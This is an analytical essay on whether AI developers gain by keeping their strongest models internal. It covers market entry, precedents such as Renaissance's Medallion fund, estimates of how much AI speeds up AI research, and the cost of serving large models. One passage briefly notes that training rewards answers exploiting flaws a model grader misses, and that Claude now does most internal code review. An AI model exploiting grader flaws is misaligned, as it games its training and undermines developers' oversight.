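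AI developers are best equipped to compete with their customers in software, where they already have expertise and customers. Entering a customer's market can also protect a developer. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, and Abramovitch notes that Cursor can train its own models on data about which code changes its users prefer. An AI developer that sells its own coding tool keeps that data and the end customer.

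*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice with a mathematical model of a developer and a separate company that adapts the developer's AI for users. The second company gets better at adapting that particular AI with experience. Merging the two removes the licence fee between them, so they invest more in adaptation, but it also commits the application to the developer's AI even if a competitor later offers one that is cheaper to adapt. The merger raises their joint profit when experience with a particular AI matters a lot, but can lower it when such experience matters little.

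A developer can enter a customer's market and still sell access to its model. For example, it can run its own coding tool and sell the same model to competing tools. Some customers may be reluctant to depend on a competitor, however. That reluctance reduces M, and the developer has to weigh this reduction against the profits from its own product.

### Ventures reported and rumoured

So far, Anthropic's reported moves into finance look more like doing business with the industry than replacing it. In August 2026, Anthropic and the hedge fund Millennium Management were jointly developing an AI risk analyst, according to *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The tool gives information to the fund's human risk managers, and Millennium was also expanding its use of Anthropic's models. A second fund, ExodusPoint, followed in September, according to Hedgeweek's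 *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*. These partnerships let Anthropic earn money from trading firms without doing the trading itself.

In drug discovery, it is less clear whether Anthropic plans to sell to drug companies or develop drugs itself. Anthropic paid about $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a startup that applies AI to biotechnology, according to an unnamed source cited in Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the purchase through its own sources, although neither company had yet responded to requests for confirmation. Abramovitch treats the deal as evidence that Anthropic may develop drugs itself. But Muppidi and Palazzolo's source said the startup's team would join a group that makes tools for the biotech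 industry, which suggests that Anthropic plans to sell to drug companies. The same expertise would also be useful if Anthropic later decided to compete with them.

Abramovitch mentions rumours that the AI company Safe Superintelligence is already trading with its own model, but gives no source for them. Abramovitch also claims that developers are keeping models internal for longer than safety testing requires, but the few dates that companies have disclosed do not establish this.

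## Firms outside AI that kept their best technology to themselves

Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982, built an exceptionally profitable trading system and then closed it to customers. The firm is the closest precedent for an AI developer that keeps its best model to itself and makes money by using it directly. Google and Amazon also built valuable technology for their own operations, but both later sold access to it.

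### The Medallion fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund trades on signals, which are statistical patterns that help predict how a price will move. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that the firm once told its investors that the French stock market was less likely to rise when it was cloudy in Paris. This signal was right only slightly more than half the time and made little money. Renaissance profits by finding many weak signals and combining them in one system.

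Outsiders could invest in Medallion in its early years. The fund gained 8.8% in 1988, its first year, and lost 4.1% in 1989. Renaissance then switched entirely to short-term trading, and the fund made 56% after fees in 1990. In 1993 the firm stopped taking new money from outsiders. It also raised its share of profits from 20% to 44%, while keeping its other fee at 5% of assets. In 2005 it removed the remaining outside investors, leaving only employees and a few people with close ties to the firm.

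Reports of the Medallion Fund's returns differ. Bloomberg put them at almost 80% a year before fees. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* gives an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, using figures from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons.

Fortune (2024) reports that Simons limited the size of Renaissance's Medallion fund because he believed its algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. A fund that buys a lot of shares pushes up the price before it has finished buying. In 2016 Renaissance was holding Medallion to between $9 billion and $10 billion and paying out the profits every six months. Suppose the fund earns 66% on $10 billion, or $6.6 billion. If doubling its size cut the return to 30%, it would earn only $6 billion.

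Once the fund is full, every dollar from a customer takes the place of one the staff could have invested. At a 66% return, the higher fees bring the firm about 32 cents a year on a customer's dollar (5 cents, plus 44% of the other 61). If the firm's owners and staff invest their own dollar instead, they keep all 66 cents. Even after subtracting the 10 cents they might have earned on that dollar elsewhere, they make 24 cents more than they would from the customer's fees. Customers are therefore worth having only until the staff are rich enough to fill the fund themselves, and money left to grow at 66% a year increases tenfold in less than five years.

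Renaissance probably didn't remove its investors to protect its secrets, because they received only returns, not trading signals. One former investor recalls phoning a number to hear a recording of the monthly results. Secrecy better explains why Renaissance doesn't sell the signals.

Renaissance has not kept its trading system completely secret by keeping it in-house. In 2003 two researchers left for a rival hedge fund, Millennium Partners, and Renaissance sued them and Millennium before settling out of court. Employees have a strong reason to stay, since Renaissance defers a quarter of their pay and invests it in its Medallion fund for four years. Competitors can also detect a pattern from the trades themselves. According to insiders cited in The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, Renaissance tries to trade each pattern so heavily that prices move and other firms can no longer spot it.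 In 2007 the firm's founder, Jim Simons, told investors in one of its other funds that several competitors undoubtedly had some of the same signals.

Those other funds are open to outsiders. Renaissance launched the Institutional Equities Fund in July 2005, the same year it completely closed Medallion to outsiders, and by 2016 its three funds for outsiders held about $26 billion. Institutional Investor reported that Medallion gained 76% in 2020, while two of the funds for outsiders had lost about 23% and 34% by late December.

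Renaissance's chief executive, Peter Brown, explained in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023) that the outside funds began with a different goal, to match the returns of the American stock market at lower risk. A strategy that can absorb $26 billion also has to differ from one that works only up to about $10 billion, so the differences between the funds don't by themselves show that Renaissance keeps the good product and sells a bad one.

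### Google's chips

Google began designing its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2013. Its engineers later wrote that they had projected the company would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google installed the first TPUs in 2015 and used them for its own services, such as search and translation. It announced the chip in 2016 but did not offer it to customers.

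In May 2017 Google announced a second version of its TPU chip and said outsiders would be able to rent it. Rentals began in February 2018 at $6.50 an hour. Several things had changed since 2015. The first TPU could only run networks Google had already trained, while the second could also train new ones, which made it useful to far more customers. Google had released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, so outside developers were already writing programs that could run on the chip. Google was also trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and needed something they did not have. The timing suggests that all of these mattered, but not which mattered most.

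Renting out the chips also revealed little about their design, because the chips stayed in Google's buildings and customers only sent them work. Google also kept a head start, using its fourth-generation TPU in 2020 while customers had to wait until at least 2021.

Google now rents these chips even to a direct competitor. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google could have used that computing power for its own research. Unlike most companies that supply a rival, Google owns a stake in its customer, so it gains when Anthropic does well. Still, the deal shows that a firm may sell a competitor one of the main inputs to AI research if the price is high enough.

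### Amazon's cloud

Amazon had to run computers on a huge scale for its online shop, and in 2006 it began renting storage and computing power to other companies through Amazon Web Services (AWS). It was mostly selling its knowledge of how to run such systems, built into a new service. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, has called it a myth that the company was renting out machines that stood idle outside the Christmas season, and said that AWS would have used up the shop's spare capacity within two months of launch. The shop did not finish moving its own web servers to AWS until 2010.

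Amazon could buy more machines as customers arrived, so serving them did not take computing power away from its retail business. An AI developer that can't get enough chips has to choose between serving customers and using the chips for its own work, at least until its suppliers can meet its demand.

Amazon also risked little by helping competitors. Netflix, which competes with Amazon in video, runs on AWS but could have rented computers elsewhere if Amazon had refused to serve it. If Amazon had kept the technology to itself, it would have missed its most profitable business. In 2024 AWS made $39.8 billion of Amazon's $68.6 billion in operating profit.

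### Secrecy in manufacturing

Three famous companies are a poor sample, especially since a firm that hides a technology successfully may never become famous for it. Two large surveys of American manufacturers provide broader evidence. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. The executives rated ways of protecting an innovation on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), with separate ratings for new products and new manufacturing processes.

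*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) uses a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories. Respondents gave the percentage of their firm's recent innovations that each method had protected effectively, rather than rating the methods. The paper's averages exclude the smallest firms and draw on about 1,100 laboratories.

| Method | Products, 1987 study | Processes, 1987 study | Products, 2000 study | Processes, 2000 study |
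| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Patents against copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 42.7% | 30.7% |

Levin and colleagues found that firms use secrecy more to protect processes than to protect products, which is how this research is usually summarized. They reason that a firm wants to advertise a new product and get it to customers, who can then examine it, whereas a process can stay inside the factory.

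In the later survey, secrecy was equally effective for products and processes. It clearly ranked first for processes only because the other methods were less effective there, while for products it tied with being first to market. The balance between the two varied by industry. Drug makers reported that secrecy protected 68% of their processes and 54% of their products, while semiconductor firms reported 58% and 60%.

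Secrecy seems to have become much more important for protecting products between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared the 33 industries covered by both and found that secrecy was among the top two methods for protecting products in none of them in the earlier survey, but in 24 in the later one. They could not explain the change. The two surveys used different questions, but a separate 1995 survey of 236 firms, with a rating scale like the earlier survey's, also ranked secrecy just behind lead time.

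For AI developers, the main limit of these surveys is that a firm can keep its methods secret and still sell its products, as a chemical company does when it sells chemicals made by a secret process. The surveys therefore support keeping methods hidden, which AI developers can do by selling access to a model without revealing its weights or how they trained it. They provide little evidence on whether a firm should refuse to sell what its methods produce.

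### When keeping it in-house pays

The cases and surveys suggest four conditions that favour keeping a technology in-house: letting others use it reveals the secret, its value falls when others have it, the owner can exploit it alone, and the owner does not need outside money. Trading signals meet all four, while AWS met hardly any. An AI model is harder to classify because it is both a product that customers pay to use and a process that the developer uses to build the next model.

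Renting out a model protects it less well than renting out a TPU protects the chip. A rival can train its own model on the rented model's answers, which is called distillation, while a chip's output doesn't help anyone build a chip. A rival can also use the rented model for its own AI research, even if it never learns how the model was made.

**Value falls when others have it.** Unlike two funds that trade on the same signal, two AI companies that use the same model for research can both make progress, although neither pulls ahead of the other. How much the developer loses by sharing the model depends on how much of its profit comes from being ahead. Most customers are not AI companies, and their use doesn't reduce the model's value in AI research, so a developer can try to refuse its rivals and sell to everyone else. Renaissance couldn't do this with its signals, because anyone who wanted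 to buy them would want to trade on them.

**The owner can exploit the technology alone.** Medallion needs data, capital and a market to trade in, and it turns a good prediction into money within seconds or months. Google could use its first TPUs on services that already had huge numbers of users. An AI developer can use a model for its own research, but that research produces a better model, which earns nothing until the developer sells it or finds another profitable use for it. Withholding one model to build the next can make sense as an investment, but withholding every model makes sense only if the developer has some other way to make money from them. Outside software and perhaps trading, it usually lacks the complementary assets that Teece describes.

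**The owner does not need outside money.** AI developers differ most from Renaissance on this point. Medallion had no use for more capital once it reached its maximum size, and its profits easily covered the cost of about 300 employees and their computers. AI developers can keep using more money to buy chips and build better models, and most rely on customers and investors for that money. Google is an exception because its advertising business could pay for its chips long before anyone rented one, and could also pay for an unreleased model. A company that depends on selling its models has much less freedom to stop selling them. Renaissance also took outsiders' money at first, and it did not remove the last outside investors from Medallion until 17 years after the fund's first year of trading.

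## Using the strongest model to speed up the firm's own research

Renaissance profits from its signals by trading on them, whereas an AI developer mainly uses an unreleased model to build the next one. This is called AI research automation, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the research that produces new AI systems. So far it is only partial, and people at the leading companies still direct the work.

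### How one model helps build the next

Much of the work of building a model is writing code to prepare data, spread training across thousands of chips and test the results. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, the software the company runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share had been in the low single digits when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In August, Anthropic described the share as a "large majority" in its Risk Report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude also improved on the hardest and least specified coding tasks, succeeding 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as Tom's Hardware reported.

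Anthropic has a Claude model review proposed code changes, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

Models also run experiments. A typical experiment trains a small model with one thing changed and compares it with an unchanged version. An agent can write the scripts, start the run, restart it after a crash and plot the results overnight. In February 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 across research, model training and security, sometimes with no human operator. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but not with full reliability.

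Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of practice tasks, each with a way to score the answer. A model can write a programming problem together with the tests that a correct solution must pass. It can also check existing tasks. Anthropic had a Mythos model search its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for any that might reward seeking power. A model can also grade answers that no simple test can judge, such as written explanations. A better grader improves training, but if there are flaws that the grader consistently misses, training will reward answers that exploit this.

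The last job is choosing what to try, which researchers call research taste. A badly chosen experiment wastes chips as well as time.

A fair test of a model's research taste would separate it from programming skill. The model could design the experiments and draw the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so being a better programmer would give the model no advantage.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Models did worse than human researchers, although the humans could discuss and revise their answers. The models also could not run experiments to correct bad guesses, as they could in real research.

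### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. Research as a whole sped up much less, because it needs more than code.

Suppose a project used to take ten days: four of coding, two of thinking and discussion, and four of waiting for experiments to run on the firm's chips.

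| What improves | Coding | Thinking | Waiting for chips | Total days | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Coding is 8 times faster | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Coding and thinking are 8 times faster | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.75 | 2.1 |
| Coding is 8 times faster and experiments need half the compute | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Even instant coding would leave six days of work. If coding and thinking both took no time, the project would still need four days of chip time, so the speed-up could not exceed a factor of 2.5. Choosing better experiments can raise this limit by reducing the computing power needed. In this example, halving the computing power the experiments need saves slightly more time than making people think eight times faster.

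The example assumes the wait for chips stays the same. If every researcher finishes coding sooner and submits more experiments, the queue gets longer and the gain shrinks. But researchers can adapt by running several projects at once or favouring ideas that need few chips.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, allows for this adaptation with a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function. It multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

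researcher's speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

overall research speed-up = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

The exponent 0.5 comes from assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. The exponent 0.55 is the weight of labour, and the other 0.45 is the weight of computing power, which the calculation holds fixed. Kwa takes this split from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On these assumptions, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

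The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, a rough central estimate was that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.83 lowers the researcher's speed-up to about 2 and the overall speed-up to about 1.5. If the eightfold figure needs no discount and AI also makes the rest of a researcher's job 1.3 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.9. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

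*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that a finished model's capability depends on training compute as well as on the methods that research produces. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubling now takes a speed-up of around ten. These estimates, which range from 3.5 to 10, depend heavily on what counts as progress.

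### How much faster research has become

The easiest way to measure the gain is to survey staff. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output. Cotra cites later, informal reports of about twelve times. Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys for their small samples and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated responses. In one METR study, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Those developers used much weaker models, but the study shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

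Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April it put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling and said most of it was in engineering rather than research judgment. In August its public Risk Report still put the speed-up below two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

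METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

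METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is close to Kwa's 1.8, but the figures are so rough that the agreement could be a coincidence.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

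The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same boost a year later, which fits the timing well. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast since then. Its reasons for that are redacted, so how much of the doubling AI caused can't be determined from public evidence.

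### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), which shows how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that word. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over many tokens, and lower is better.

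In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The models were tested on text from OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Across these three models, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

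*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The fall shows that OpenAI's base models were improving much faster, but not why. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. The data fit this account. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), so any improvement after that stall would look steep.

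Better data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient with computing power, while newer methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI could still have played a large role, because it can help select and write data, but people could also have produced the same improvement. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

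OpenAI's test set is also small, and the chart may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the slow early trend but could not by itself cause a break in 2026.

Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. The general capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Pachocki himself expects that a burst of discoveries in pretraining, like the recent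 one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, which would be after the fall in loss that OpenAI has already recorded. METR's work inside Anthropic is therefore better evidence of what AI assistance has done so far.

### What early access is worth

A developer that starts using a new model before anyone else gets a better research assistant for a few months. The research time it gains depends on how much the new model improves on the assistant its staff already had:

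time gained = length of early use × (new research speed ÷ old research speed − 1)

Suppose existing models already let the firm work at 1.5 times its pace without AI, and the new one raises this to 1.7. Over fifteen weeks, as with Mythos Preview, the firm would gain two weeks of research. If the new model raised the speed to 2, the gain would be five weeks. On the same assumptions, Anthropic would lose between two and five days of research to its 14-day waiting period.

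These gains are modest for a single model, but they may compound over successive models, and they can matter a great deal when competitors are only weeks apart. The firm can also get them quickly, because staff don't have to wait for the public safeguards. A firm that judges internal use to be safe therefore has a strong reason to start using a helpful new model immediately.

But the firm gains those weeks whether or not it sells the model, so Model 2's usefulness to Anthropic's researchers explains their heavy use of it but doesn't explain why nobody else could use it.

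## Scarce computing power and the cost of serving the largest models

A developer's researchers can't use the chips that are running models for customers. The number of chips this takes away from research depends on how many a large model needs and how many customers can share them.

### The chips needed for one copy

To respond quickly, a model needs its weights in the chips' own memory. If a model has two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte, the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 chips.

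The developer also needs memory for a separate KV cache for each user. The cache stores the model's intermediate results for all the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It grows with the length of the text.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides serving into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the customer's whole input in parallel, and their calculation speed limits how fast they can do it. Each parameter in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch's calculations, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token.

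In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time. The chips have to read the weights from memory again for every token, so the usual bottleneck is memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data out of memory. But the chips can use one reading of the weights to produce the next token for many users at once. This technique, called batching, makes large models affordable to serve.

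### A cost per million tokens

The cost of serving the two-trillion-parameter model can be worked out from a few assumptions:

- The developer uses 32 chips, which leaves 560 gigabytes for caches. Each chip costs $2.50 an hour, or $80 an hour for the group.
- Each chip reads one terabyte a second. An H100 can read about 3.35 on paper, but Epoch found that real systems achieve about 30% of the theoretical figure.
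- Each user has about 8,000 tokens of text, and the cache for it takes up one gigabyte.

At each step, the chips read 2,000 gigabytes of weights plus one gigabyte per user, and every user gets one token:

seconds per step = (2,000 + users) ÷ 32,000

cost per million tokens = ($80 ÷ 3,600) × seconds per step × 1,000,000 ÷ users

| Users sharing the chips | Time per step | Cost per million output tokens |
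| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 milliseconds | $1,390 |
| 10 | 63 milliseconds | $140 |
| 100 | 66 milliseconds | $15 |
| 500 | 78 milliseconds | $3.50 |

Going from one user to 500 slows each step by only a quarter and cuts the cost by a factor of 400.

The chips must also calculate fast enough to serve every user. Suppose the model uses 200 billion parameters per token and reads eight tokens for each one it writes. If each chip performs a quadrillion operations a second, the group can handle about 8,900 output tokens a second, more than the 6,400 that 500 users would receive. If the model used all two trillion parameters for every token, calculation speed would limit output, and the cost would rise to about $25 per million output tokens.

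At 78 milliseconds a step, each user gets about 13 tokens a second, well below Epoch's minimum acceptable speed of 35. Developers can raise the speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. Epoch estimates that this can triple decoding speed when bandwidth is the bottleneck. The 32 chips could then serve about 250 users at 35 tokens a second, for roughly $2.50 per million tokens.

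Long jobs cost far more to serve. A coding agent working with 128,000 tokens of text would need a 16-gigabyte cache, so the spare memory would hold caches for only 35 users, and the cost would rise to about $51 per million tokens. The effect of long inputs is even larger in Epoch's fuller calculation. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when they are 128,000 tokens long.

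Reasoning further multiplies the cost of serving a model. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer produces 41 times as many tokens as one that answers immediately. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

These figures cover only chips, and they assume steady demand. If a group of chips built for 500 users serves an average of 100, because demand falls at night or some capacity is kept free for busy hours, each token costs four times as much.

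### Where developers' chips go

OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between customers and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and development.

Training the models that customers eventually use takes a minority of AI developers' research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, though these two estimates have wide error ranges. At all three companies, the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released.

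If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, about 50% of its computing power went to customers, 45% to experiments and other research, and 5% to final training runs. The chips used to serve customers would therefore otherwise go mainly to experiments, and a developer can postpone the less promising experiments when customers pay well.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each had an H100's memory and bandwidth, half of them could run about 27,000 copies of the two-trillion-parameter model. Whether that is enough depends on how customers use the model. With 500 users per copy, OpenAI could serve nearly 14 million people at once, which might be enough for a chatbot with a billion users, most of them inactive at any moment. With 35 long-running agents per copy, it could run fewer than a million agents at once, which could be far too few.

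### Whether supply can keep up

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4 times a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year.

The demand figure comes partly from the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed. Providers must therefore have kept up with that part of demand, presumably by using smaller models, more efficient software and chips that had been idle. Epoch acknowledges that it doesn't know how large the models were. Its estimate is better evidence of a coming shortage of tokens from large models than of a shortage of AI in general.

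For some kinds of work, supply has also grown faster than that estimate. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. Tenfold growth in demand would still outpace the growth in agent capacity.

Market prices are a more direct test of whether computing power is scarce. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because these prices usually fall, the increase indicates a real shortage, but it is smaller than would be expected if demand had far exceeded supply.

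Individual developers have felt the shortage more sharply. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours in the spring. Ojha, in *The Compute Crunch*, describes a leaked OpenAI memo that called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep" and blamed it for throttling and poor reliability. OpenAI has been short of chips too. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company was passing up some opportunities because it lacked computing power.

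Anthropic has since bought far more computing power. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and has committed to spend much more. New chips relieve a shortage only once they are installed, so a developer that underestimates demand may have to ration computing power for months.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5

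OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from paying customers partly to free up resources for its successors. The company had launched the model on February 27, 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as a research preview of OpenAI's largest chat model.

OpenAI charged API customers $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API, because it had to balance supporting current products against building future ones.

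On April 14, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API three months later. OpenAI (2025) said that a new model, GPT-4.1, offered similar or better performance in many important areas at much lower cost and with less delay. A spokesperson quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5* gave a second reason, "to prioritize building future models". GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying subscribers.

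The two reasons partly conflict. If GPT-4.1 was just as good, few customers would have kept paying at least 15 times as much for GPT-4.5, so shutting down GPT-4.5 would have freed few busy chips. The two reasons could both be true if OpenAI was reserving chips for GPT-4.5 even though customers used it lightly, but the company published no usage figures that would settle this.

GPT-4.5's performance suggests that demand for it was limited. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred it to GPT-4o 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites an independent coding test on which GPT-4.5 scored 45%, while the much cheaper o3-mini scored 60%.

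Some developers still badly wanted GPT-4.5, and one wrote in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that they would pay more to keep it. OpenAI could have raised the price until only such customers remained, but chose to remove the model.

### Why not charge a higher price?

A developer short of chips can still release a model if it charges a high price, and the revenue can even increase the computing power available for research. Suppose customers pay $50 per million output tokens for the two-trillion-parameter model, and an average of 100 users share each group of 32 chips. Each chip then earns about $8.60 an hour and costs $2.50. With the difference, the developer could rent two more chips for its researchers.

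This works only if there are chips to rent. There usually are, at a price, because the five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A developer may not be able to arrange such a deal in time for a launch, so a shortage can justify delaying a model. It can justify never selling the model only if the shortage lasts and customers won't pay enough for the developer to outbid other users of chips.

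Even a very expensive model would need few simultaneous users for batching to be efficient enough to break even. The group of 32 chips costs about $700,000 a year, and at $50 per million output tokens it breaks even with 28 users at a time. At GPT-4.5's price of $150, it needs only ten. Spare copies for reliability might multiply these numbers several times, but they would still be trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

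A model already in heavy internal use needs even fewer outside customers, because they could share the copies its developer has to keep running for its own staff. If 100 employees' agents are using a copy, adding 100 customers slows each step by about 5%. Until the memory fills up, those customers require almost no extra chips. The developer might prefer to keep its own work on separate machines, but for security rather than because computing power is scarce.

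Existing customers are a more serious concern. A high API price doesn't limit use by subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee. If a developer adds an expensive model to a subscription, it has to cap use or let other services slow down. It can avoid this by selling the model only by the token. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4.5, possibly because it is easier to cap a subscriber's messages than to support businesses that have built products around a model.

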